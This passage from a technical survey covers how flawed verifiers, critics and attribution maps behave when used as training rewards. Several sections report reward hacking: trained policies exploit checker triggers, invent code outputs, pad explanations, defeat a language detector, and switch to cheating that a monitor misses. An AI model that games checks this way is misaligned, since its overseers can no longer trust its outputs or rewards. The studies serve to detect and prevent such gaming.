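| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog photos, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier relied on it. These measurements are similarities, not rates, but they resemble the results of a detector with high recall, an equally high false-alarm rate and therefore a $J$ near zero. If the maps had been tested only on classifiers that used the tag, they would have seemed to work well. None of the four methods reliably revealed when a classifier relied on the blurred background, so combining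 them would probably not have helped.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of a dog-breed classifier's predictions and asked whether they would recommend it for use, with or without a hint about what might be wrong. Without the hint, no type of explanation led people to clearly reject the flawed classifiers. With the hint, only people who saw scores for named concepts, such as "stripes", clearly rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the flaw is unknown.

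### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a large family of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

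An example with one feature shows the difficulty. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and two models, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 for both models. But at $x = 1$, $f$ has slope 1 and $g$ has slope −1, so we can't tell from the score whether raising the feature further would raise or lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models, including neural networks of moderate size, the same thing can happen with any two local behaviors that someone might want to tell apart. If $r$ is the lowest recall and $f$ the highest false-alarm rate that a test can have across those models, any test based only on complete and linear scores satisfies

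$$r - f \le 0$$

The left side is the worst-case $J$, so such a test has no guarantee of beating a coin flip.

Attribution could be easier on trained networks than in the worst case. For one simple family of curves, the sign of the score was still wrong between a quarter and half of the time. On networks trained on eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler local methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

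The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients when the changes are small enough, because gradients measure the slope directly. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times with different values of the feature and recording the outputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for correlated features, where scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions but scores for groups can succeed. For text, this seems to favor scoring steps or claims over single tokens, since the tokens within a step depend heavily on one another.

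### What changed by 2026

Several tests from 2026 follow the advice to intervene on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of the definition of faithfulness. A map's scores must predict what happens when the input changes, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Gradients fail the first condition because a slope doesn't predict the effect of removing a whole word. Deletion tests without retraining fail the second. Their results also depend on choices that can seem minor. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, lists the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one.

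Attribution scores can predict the size of a feature's effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 features of a sparse autoencoder with the effects of steering the model along those features. For a linear classifier, the size of the SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but the sign of the scores had almost no relation to the direction of the effects. The classifier's weights did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. A mask of non-negative weights requires only the size of each effect, whereas signed credit for each token also requires the direction, so SHAP scores are a weaker basis for signed credit.

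Reliability also varies with the model. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 15 methods on ten image architectures by checking whether the highest point of each method's map fell on the object. Grad-CAM was nearly perfect on convolutional networks. On EfficientViT, a type of vision transformer, it did worse than random points because that model lacks the final spatial layer Grad-CAM uses. Plain gradient maps scored from 0.54 to 0.90 across the ten architectures. The high scores may overstate reliability, since the objects were mostly large and centered, and a map that always peaks near the middle would do well.

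*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audits medical heat maps for both faithfulness and accuracy. It compares each map with boxes in shifted or random positions, checks it against outlines that radiologists drew, and covers the image patch by patch to see which patches affect the output. Every vision-language model it audited failed at least one of these tests. The ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so maps can be reliable, but a developer has to check this for the particular method and model.

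### Critics that judge well and locate badly

Critics and step verifiers mark errors directly, so testing them is mostly a matter of measuring their accuracy. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* that LLMs are poor at finding reasoning errors, and that a trained classifier could locate mistakes without writing a critique.

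Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 math solutions in which people marked the earliest wrong step. The critic must name that step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so flagging everything or nothing earns zero. Language models that were only prompted to critique did better than models trained to score steps. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic only on whole solutions, and it still beat methods trained on step labels. A combined score like the one in *ProcessBench* mixes all kinds of errors, so it can rise while the critic keeps missing one kind.

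Tang and colleagues also found that a critic's verdicts can become much more accurate while its critiques barely improve revisions. Fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter critic's accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6% when it judged solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. But when the policy used the critiques to revise its solutions, its accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many correct verdicts rested on faulty reasoning, and much of the advice was vague. Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%, and adding a reward for successful revisions raised it to 21.2%.

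Higher recall usually brings more false alarms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports this trade-off for CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew where those errors were. Searching for more comprehensive critiques caught more bugs but also produced more invented ones, and the researchers could choose the balance between the two. People working with the critic invented fewer bugs than the critic did alone. If the flags themselves serve as the reward, a more comprehensive search helps training only if it raises $J$.

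### Scoring an error versus searching for it

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) measures error localization token by token in *self-distillation*. In this method, a policy writes a solution, then the teacher, a copy of the same model, processes that solution with a correct one also in its context. Training moves the policy's predictions toward the teacher's, with the largest updates where the two differ most, so the teacher works as a localizer.

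The experiment used wrong solutions to competition mathematics and to logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. A grader model marked the wrong sentences, and a mark counted as a *gold error* if both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it. The experiment compared two signals around these errors. The first was the shift in the teacher's whole next-token distribution, which should be largest at an error. The second was the change in log-probability of the token the policy wrote, which should be negative there. Any added text shifts a model's predictions somewhat, so the experiment subtracted the shift caused by adding a solution to an unrelated problem.

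Their *error-span Z* compares the signal just after the first gold error with the signal in sound passages of the same solution:

$$Z = \frac{\bar s_{\text{error}} - \text{mean}_k(\bar s_k)}{\text{sd}_k(\bar s_k)}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{error}}$ is the average signal over the 20 tokens after the wrong sentence, and each $\bar s_k$ is the average over one of 12 equally long windows after earlier sound sentences. Maniparambil and colleagues also subtracted the value they got by treating a random sound sentence as the error, so a signal with no information about errors averages zero. The results for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, were as follows.

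| What the teacher has in view | Location: puzzles | Location: medium math | Location: hard math | Correction: puzzles | Correction: medium math | Correction: hard math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| The model's own critique | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

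A useful localizer needs a positive location value and a negative correction value. Giving the teacher the correct solution barely changed its predictions at the error, and on hard math it made the wrong token slightly *more* likely. Li and colleagues had found a weak signal when the reference was only a number. Here the reference was a full solution, so a lack of information can't fully explain the weak signal. An 8-billion-parameter teacher did no better.

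Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires searching for the discrepancy between the wrong solution and a correct one. Predicting the next token doesn't require this comparison, but a model can make it while writing a critique. With the same correct solution in view, GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a gold error in 57% of the wrong puzzle solutions, 62% of the medium math solutions and 67% of the hard ones. The rates were 22–27% for Qwen3-8B and 18–21% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own solutions.

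The lower figures are weaker than they look because the prompt allowed up to five quotes and favored recall over precision. These solutions are about 500 sentences long, so five randomly placed quotes would land that close to any given error about 11% of the time. Some of the small model's failures came from misquoting, since only 64–77% of its quotes matched the solution word for word. GPT-5.2 itself found gold errors in only 33–56% of solutions by two larger models, whose reasoning was two to three times as long. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer critics probably do better.

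When the teacher could see a GPT-5.2 critique, it reacted strongly at the errors and lowered the probability of the wrong tokens. The quotation in the critique accounted for most of the teacher's ability to locate the error, and the explanation accounted for much of its ability to correct it. On the puzzles, removing the explanations reduced the critique's location value only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.71, but weakened its correction value from −0.62 to −0.16.

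GPT-5.2 wrote critiques and also helped decide which errors counted, which could inflate its error-span Z. The percentages avoid this problem because they include every error that Claude accepted. Maniparambil and colleagues also repeated the test on ProcessBench, using errors marked by people and critiques written by GPT-5. The teacher again located errors far better with a critique than with the correct solution. The corrective effect appeared when the critique pointed inside the marked error and disappeared when it pointed elsewhere, so a critic's mistakes in locating errors carry over directly into the token-level signal.

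A weak critic can still help. In a small training run on 320 puzzles, adding critiques from GPT-5-mini to an existing self-distillation method raised accuracy on larger puzzles from 56.7% to 60.6%. With the policy as its own critic, accuracy reached 59.3%, a gain about two-thirds as large. All the critics could see the correct solution, so the result doesn't show that a model can find its errors unaided.

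### Three checks for token credit

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, examined the same kind of teacher score and proposed three checks before anyone uses it as credit for tokens:

1. Does the score track success? Average it over each solution and test whether right solutions score higher than wrong ones.
2. Does the hint come from the solution it helps to score? If so, the score may measure agreement between a text and its own description.
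3. What does the training loss do with the score? Centering, clipping and weighting can change which tokens receive credit, and even its sign.

The score has a real theoretical appeal. Let $q_1(v \mid s)$ be the probability of token $v$ after the prefix $s$ among continuations that will succeed, and $q_0(v \mid s)$ the same among those that will fail. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{q_1(v \mid s)}{q_0(v \mid s)} = \text{logit}\, P(\text{success} \mid s, v) - \text{logit}\, P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

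where $\text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This ratio ranks tokens exactly by how much they improve the chance of success. In practice, developers replace $q_1$ and $q_0$ with the model's predictions after a helpful and a misleading hint, and nothing guarantees that hints produce the right distributions.

In an experiment with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a right solution scored above a wrong one 50.5% of the time, which is chance level. An external judge with the same information picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so here too the information was available but the score didn't reflect it. Hints written from a different attempt at the same problem gave no reliable improvement. Training on the outcome alone reached 64.2% accuracy, while five ways of adding the token score reached 24.2–33.9%. In a separate analysis, 57–71% of the total token credit fell on the 10% of tokens the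 model was least certain about.

On biology questions, with the correct answer as the hint, Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result. With the model's thinking mode on, right solutions outscored wrong ones 81% of the time, and training raised accuracy from 26.3% to 54.3%. With thinking mode off, right solutions scored higher 92% of the time, and accuracy rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. The two experiments differ in model, subject, hint and training method, so they don't prove that the first check predicts success, but the check takes little enough compute to run every time.

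The check can also mislead. A score that depends only on the final answer may separate right from wrong solutions without locating any errors. A score could also rank the alternatives correctly at every token but on a scale that varies from token to token, which would distort the average.

Combining several hints may make the teacher's score more reliable. *AVSD* (2026) shows the teacher a full solution, a partial one and the final answer in turn. The average of the three signals sets the direction of each token's update, and the part specific to one hint can only adjust the update's size. On competition mathematics, this method beat the strongest alternatives in accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and 2.2 with Qwen3-4B. These gains don't establish that the signal is strongest at errors.

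A score that tracks success can still fail once something optimizes it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports such a case with sparse-autoencoder features from Octo, a model that controls robots. In a small pilot, the features were associated with task outcomes. The researchers then had the robot choose the candidate actions with the highest feature scores. These actions scored well above random choices, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four episodes are very few, and SAEPO did improve mathematical reasoning with scores from a sparse autoencoder. But the gap between score and success illustrates *selection error*, the extra error that appears when optimization favors outputs that the scorer overrates. A test on ordinary outputs can't reveal this error because it doesn't include that optimization.

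### A test procedure

These results suggest a fairly short test to run before training.

1. Sample outputs from the policy that will undergo training. Results on another model's outputs may not carry over, as GPT-5.2's drop on longer solutions suggests. Repeat the test during training, because the mix of errors changes.
2. Have people mark the errors in at least part of the sample and sort them by kind before anyone runs the localizer. Plant extra errors of the rare kinds, and report them separately from natural ones. Set aside sound passages from similar positions to measure false alarms.
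3. Compare the localizer with random flags, equal in number, and with a simple rule such as flagging the last step. For a saliency map, also run the same method on a network with random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks for at least one randomization test of this type, along with one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
4. Intervene on the flagged parts. Repair a flagged step, let the policy continue from there, and compare its success rate with the rate after rewriting an unflagged step.
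5. Report recall separately for each kind of error, with a margin of uncertainty, next to the false-alarm rate.

For an invented step verifier, the table from the last step might look like this:

| Kind of error | Errors in the sample | Flagged | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 120 | 108 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.94 |
| Misread quantity | 80 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.21–0.41 |
| Missing case | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.52 |

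Overall recall is 0.63, but recall on misread quantities is clearly low. The estimate for missing cases is the same as for misread quantities, but with only 20 examples the true recall could be above one half, so the developer would need more examples to draw a conclusion. With about 80 errors of one kind, the interval narrows to roughly 0.1 on either side of the estimate. Even a localizer that flags none of 30 errors of one kind could have a recall of up to about 0.1 on that kind.

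## Predicting which localizer errors training will amplify

Training amplifies a localizer's error if the policy can learn to produce more of the outputs that are rewarded because of that error. Gupta and Joshi draw this as the main lesson from their 58 studies of imperfect checkers, and it leads them to conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In their account, random mistakes mostly slow learning. Misses that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic mistakes that the policy can't trigger, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, gradually reduce accuracy or have a bounded effect. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most tasks were mathematical.

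Most of these studies use a checker's verdict on a whole output as the reward, so their results apply most directly to pipelines that turn a localizer's flags into the reward. The evidence of collapse is only suggestive for pipelines that just mask a trusted outcome reward, where a miss adds nothing to the policy's reward.

### Misses that the policy can trigger

A *trigger* is a feature of the output that causes the checker to make a mistake. The main evidence on triggers comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with a known exact answer, and built mistakes into an otherwise perfect checker. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

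| Mistake built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
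| Accepts any output with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker accepted near misses, it was approving almost every output by about step 50. Outputs within nearly every group then received equal rewards, so learning stalled.

The two trigger words had such different effects because of the behavior that came with them. The polite opening was followed by ordinary, mostly correct working. With the programming word, the policy learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the result instead of doing the arithmetic.

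The study measures this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

$C(t)$ is the average of $A^*$, the advantage a perfect checker would give, over the outputs $y$ that contain the trigger. It is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be right. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate model on each. Four of the runs show the pattern.

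| Phrase's frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that appears with right answers spreads with them, and training stalls once most outputs contain it. A phrase that appears with wrong answers either fades or takes over, depending on how common it is at the start. The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage and differ in frequency by a factor of about two, but one was harmless and the other ruined the model.

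A developer can compute both numbers for a suspected blind spot before training, using a sample of outputs with trusted outcomes. The developer can then use them to rank blind spots by risk, but the point at which a trigger takes over will probably vary by task.

The checker's initial miss rate was a poor predictor of the models' final accuracy. One comparison tested a checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one against a checker that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but left both models less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that it systematically pushed the policy toward answers that were too high or too low.

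Unreliable triggers did much less harm. When the programming word worked only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. A right answer always earned the reward, so it earned more on average than a trigger that sometimes failed. For a localizer whose flags set the reward, raising recall on a blind spot from zero to one half may therefore matter more than raising it from one half to one.

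Whether a policy exploits a trigger also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote the programming word trained about as well with the localizer as with a perfect checker. So a localizer that is safe for one policy could still fail with another.

Policies learned to avoid false alarms. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector fail. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can't avoid false alarms this way if they cover a whole subject, because it then gets no useful signal on that subject.

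A perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse took one on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The general pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. All these runs used one arithmetic task with artificial triggers, while real localizers may have several blind spots that interact.

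### Rewarding the reasons a model cites

A localizer has to pick out the parts of an output that matter. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied rewards for a similar task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained models to explain the decisions of access rules, which determine whether a software agent may carry out a request. Each set of rules uses ten features of the request, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the exact reasons for every decision. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set.

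The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of the best-matching reason's features that the explanation cites. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five others. Its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and its reward is about 0.55. Citing only the three would earn 1.

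Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven flawed verifiers and audited each one before training. They wrote explanations of known quality for 60 requests, including padded and partial ones, and measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that, given two explanations of different quality, it scores the worse one higher. Ties count as one half, and chance level is 0.5. (In the robot example above, the same term described the effect of optimizing a score.) For a verifier that only accepts or rejects outputs that are either right or wrong, selection error equals $(1 - J)/2$, so it extends $J$ to graded scores.

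They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps and measured its true reward on rules it hadn't seen. True reward was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two seeds.

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
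| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features fix the decision, but ignores surplus ones | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads whether each feature was cited 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse grouping | Can't distinguish between related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
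| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. Under the sufficiency verifier, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The recall-only verifier led to the same padding.

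The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage than sufficiency, because almost every output stated the right decision. The rewards within each group were therefore equal, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Coarse grouping did little harm because it rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher. Still, one of its two runs lost 0.065 relative to the exact reward, more than the 0.05 limit Arunkumar and colleagues had set for calling an error harmless. The language-model judge also did well, although they had informally expected the policy to exploit it. They audited the judge on a different set of rules, so its selection error isn't strictly comparable with the others.

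Damage, the loss of true reward compared with exact training, roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps with any learning signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for *optimistic* verifiers, which overrate explanations on average, and 0.77 for *pessimistic* ones, which underrate them. Optimistic verifiers therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same ranking error, although the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 1.7 to 7.3.

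The size of the damage did not replicate. In a second implementation, the sufficiency verifier reduced accuracy by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs. Accuracy fell in all ten replication runs, and the loss was more than two standard errors above zero in seven. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of training didn't explain the gap. The researchers trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and all the measurable damage came from one family of tasks. The audit is therefore better suited to ranking verifiers than to predicting how much one will reduce accuracy.

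These results apply most directly to training critics. A critic rewarded for recall alone can raise its reward by flagging more, just as the model here raised its reward by citing more. For masks, the results suggest that a localizer can be imprecise about an error's location as long as it still ranks better outputs above worse ones, but Arunkumar and colleagues didn't test masks.

Padding can also look like an improvement. In tests on real access rules, the model trained on sufficiency cited nearly every feature and got the highest combined score of the trained models, 0.779, even though its precision was tied for the lowest.

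### Whether misses cost more than false alarms

Gupta and Joshi conclude that misses do more harm than false alarms at equal $J$, as in the unit-test experiment by Rad and colleagues. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic. They kept the overall share of wrong rewards fixed and varied how many were misses. Accuracy after training was lower when most of the wrong rewards were misses.

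Mitsuhashi and colleagues, however, found false alarms more damaging than misses when they added random errors to the rewards for grade-school math problems, according to a summary by Arunkumar and colleagues. In the decimal experiment, random false alarms also hurt OLMo more than random misses at the same rate, but random misses hurt Qwen more.

The results disagree partly because the experiments hold different quantities equal. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time and 5% of all rewards are wrong. If all the errors are misses, the checker accepts half of the wrong answers and $J$ is 0.5. If they are all false alarms, it rejects only about 6% of right answers and $J$ is 0.94. So when the share of wrong rewards is fixed, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, misses weaken the signal more once the policy is usually right. When $J$ is fixed instead, Rad and colleagues' equation implies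 that misses do more harm while the policy usually fails, and false alarms do more harm once it usually succeeds. This may be why false alarms did more harm to OLMo, which reached higher accuracy than Qwen.

A larger difference appears when the errors are systematic. Training moves a policy toward outputs that trigger misses and away from those that trigger false alarms, so misses become more common and false alarms rarer. Gupta and Joshi say it is unresolved whether developers should prioritize avoiding misses or maximize $J$. The experiments above suggest that avoiding misses matters more when the policy can trigger them, and that $J$ is a better guide when errors are random.

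### Errors that follow the policy's own beliefs

Some checkers depend on the policy itself. In *self-rewarding* training, the policy answers a question many times, and its most common answer serves as the answer key. Suppose 10 of 16 outputs share a wrong answer, 3 are right, and the other 3 give different wrong answers. The 10 earn a reward and the 3 right ones don't, so 13 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If the most common answer had been right, all 16 rewards would have been correct.

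Tan and colleagues varied how closely the rewards followed the policy's own answers. Following them more closely improved training when the most common answer was right, but strengthened wrong updates when that answer was wrong. Under actual self-rewarding methods, reward errors accumulated during training and shifted toward misses.

Pooling answers from several policies and giving partial credit in proportion to an answer's popularity reduced the problem. In the example, rewarding each answer by its share of the 16 outputs would cut the average reward error from 0.81 to 0.55. The full method beat the best self-rewarding baseline by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on true labels.

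Wrong answer keys have a similar effect when they come from a model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reexamined a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong, and found that 16.4% of its labels were correct. They removed the correct labels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. On math benchmarks, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when trained on clean labels, and no better than when rewarded only for the answer's format.

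A wrong key causes false alarms on right answers and misses on one particular wrong answer. Since these wrong keys were mistakes the same model had made, the policy could match them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher on the noisy data, and its outputs became less varied. With half the labels wrong, none of five modified algorithms, including a correction designed for random noise, did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO.

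These results are compatible with the evidence that training tolerates noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions at random lowered the score on a math benchmark by only about 4 points. In Zhu and Kang's data, 10% wrong labels lowered the score by 1.5 points, so even errors that matched the model's own did limited harm at low rates. Ordinary human mistakes can do more harm. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 62% of a sample of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Training on the uncorrected examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy.

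A localizer may be wrong about the same things as the policy, especially if it is a copy of the policy or was trained on the policy's judgments. It would then miss the errors that the policy makes most confidently. None of these studies used such a localizer in training, so this extension is plausible but untested.

### Filtering out tokens with a noisy classifier

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a real token-level localizer for a different purpose: to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving other knowledge. A classifier flagged medical tokens in the training text, and a mask gave those tokens zero weight in the loss. A second version also hid the flagged tokens from the model. A miss here is a medical token that the model still learns from.

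Hiding the flagged tokens worked despite an error rate of about 11% per token. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30.

Adding random label errors still made filtering much less effective. The first added errors did the most harm, and then the effect leveled off. Flipping 10% of the classifier's labels raises its total error rate from 11% to about 19%. Random errors are probably more harmful here than in reinforcement learning because the model learns some of the unwanted material directly from each missed token, while a missed error in a masked reward only leaves out a correction.

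Lowering the classifier's threshold compensated for some of the errors. It removed nearly all the medical text along with a good deal of other text, and larger models could still learn general skills from what remained. But the lower threshold also worsened performance on other subjects at every model size tested, up to 521 million parameters.

The classifier didn't need precise training labels. It was only slightly worse when Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document. A larger token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels also outperformed the weaker one, but a document classifier trained this way did not. A localizer can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from. This result may not extend to factual or reasoning errors, which are harder to recognize from a few words than a medical topic is.

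### Routing flagged cases to removable parameters

When flags are used to filter training data, any example they miss trains the whole model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) instead uses flags to decide which parameters an example trains. The method runs the network as usual but multiplies the gradients by weights that depend on the example, so flagged examples update only a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part, which ideally removes the unwanted behavior.

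Unflagged examples can update the whole network, but Cloud and colleagues proposed that they mostly strengthen the chosen part because it already handles similar material. They call this effect *absorption*. In one experiment, they routed only the token for "California" to a single internal dimension, but the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. The method also outperformed filtering when only some of the unwanted text had labels. In a small grid game, it worked with labels on 1% of the data.

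In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlabeled material leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and then tried to remove its Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without routing. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. The *leakage* was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.007, compared with 1 by definition for filtering. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models.

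The unlabeled Spanish was a random sample, so this is evidence of tolerance to random misses and not to blind spots. Spanish is also easy to tell apart from English. The model's English was somewhat worse with routing than with filtering.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested routing with a monitor that missed some kinds of cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles whose tests it could also pass by cheating in several ways. The monitor caught every instance of one kind of cheating and none of the others. When they penalized flagged outputs, the model stopped cheating in the way the monitor caught, but a kind it missed rose from 1.6% of outputs to about 26%. The monitor's error had become a gap in the trained model, and changing the size of the penalty didn't prevent it.

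With routing, flagged outputs updated only a removable set of added neurons, while unflagged ones updated both that set and a permanent one. The monitor didn't affect the reward. After Ward and colleagues deleted the removable set, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero, and the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A version with the same neurons but no routing still cheated on about 22% of outputs.

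Absorption may not explain this result, because the policy could keep earning full rewards from the kind of cheating that the monitor caught, so training put little pressure on it to find other kinds. This alternative explanation can't apply to a supervised experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, because its training examples were fixed in advance. Only a random 20% of the cheating examples in that experiment were labeled, yet the routed model didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even with a prompt that told it to. The untrained model cheated on about 30%. However, each method had only one training run, and the differences were unclear without that prompt.

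Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak. In small test environments, they didn't find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They also deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often a penalty would create a learned gap in practice. Routing can also fail if useful skills end up in the deleted neurons, or if flagged and unflagged errors have too little in common for the same neurons to handle both.

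## Training reasoning models with step-level error-finders

Mathematical reasoning suits step-level error-finders because solutions divide into steps and an answer key gives an independent check on the result. A developer collects step labels, trains a process reward model (PRM) on them or prompts a general-purpose model to act as a critic, and chooses a rule for turning the model's verdicts into rewards. Mistakes can enter at every stage, and the choice of rule affects how much harm the earlier mistakes do.

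### Step labels from sampled continuations

Labeling steps by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers use *Monte Carlo estimation* instead. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and compare the final answers with the answer key. A *soft* label is the share of these continuations that end in the right answer. A *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Either label measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, which depends on the model as well as the step.

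Suppose the model continues the notebook solution eight times after "20 − 12 = 9". If even one continuation rechecks the subtraction and answers 8 dollars, the hard label marks the wrong step as correct. On a difficult problem, the model may make a mistake after a correct step in all eight continuations, and the correct step is then marked as wrong. A PRM trained on these labels will tend to miss errors that are easy to fix and to flag correct steps that are hard to continue from.

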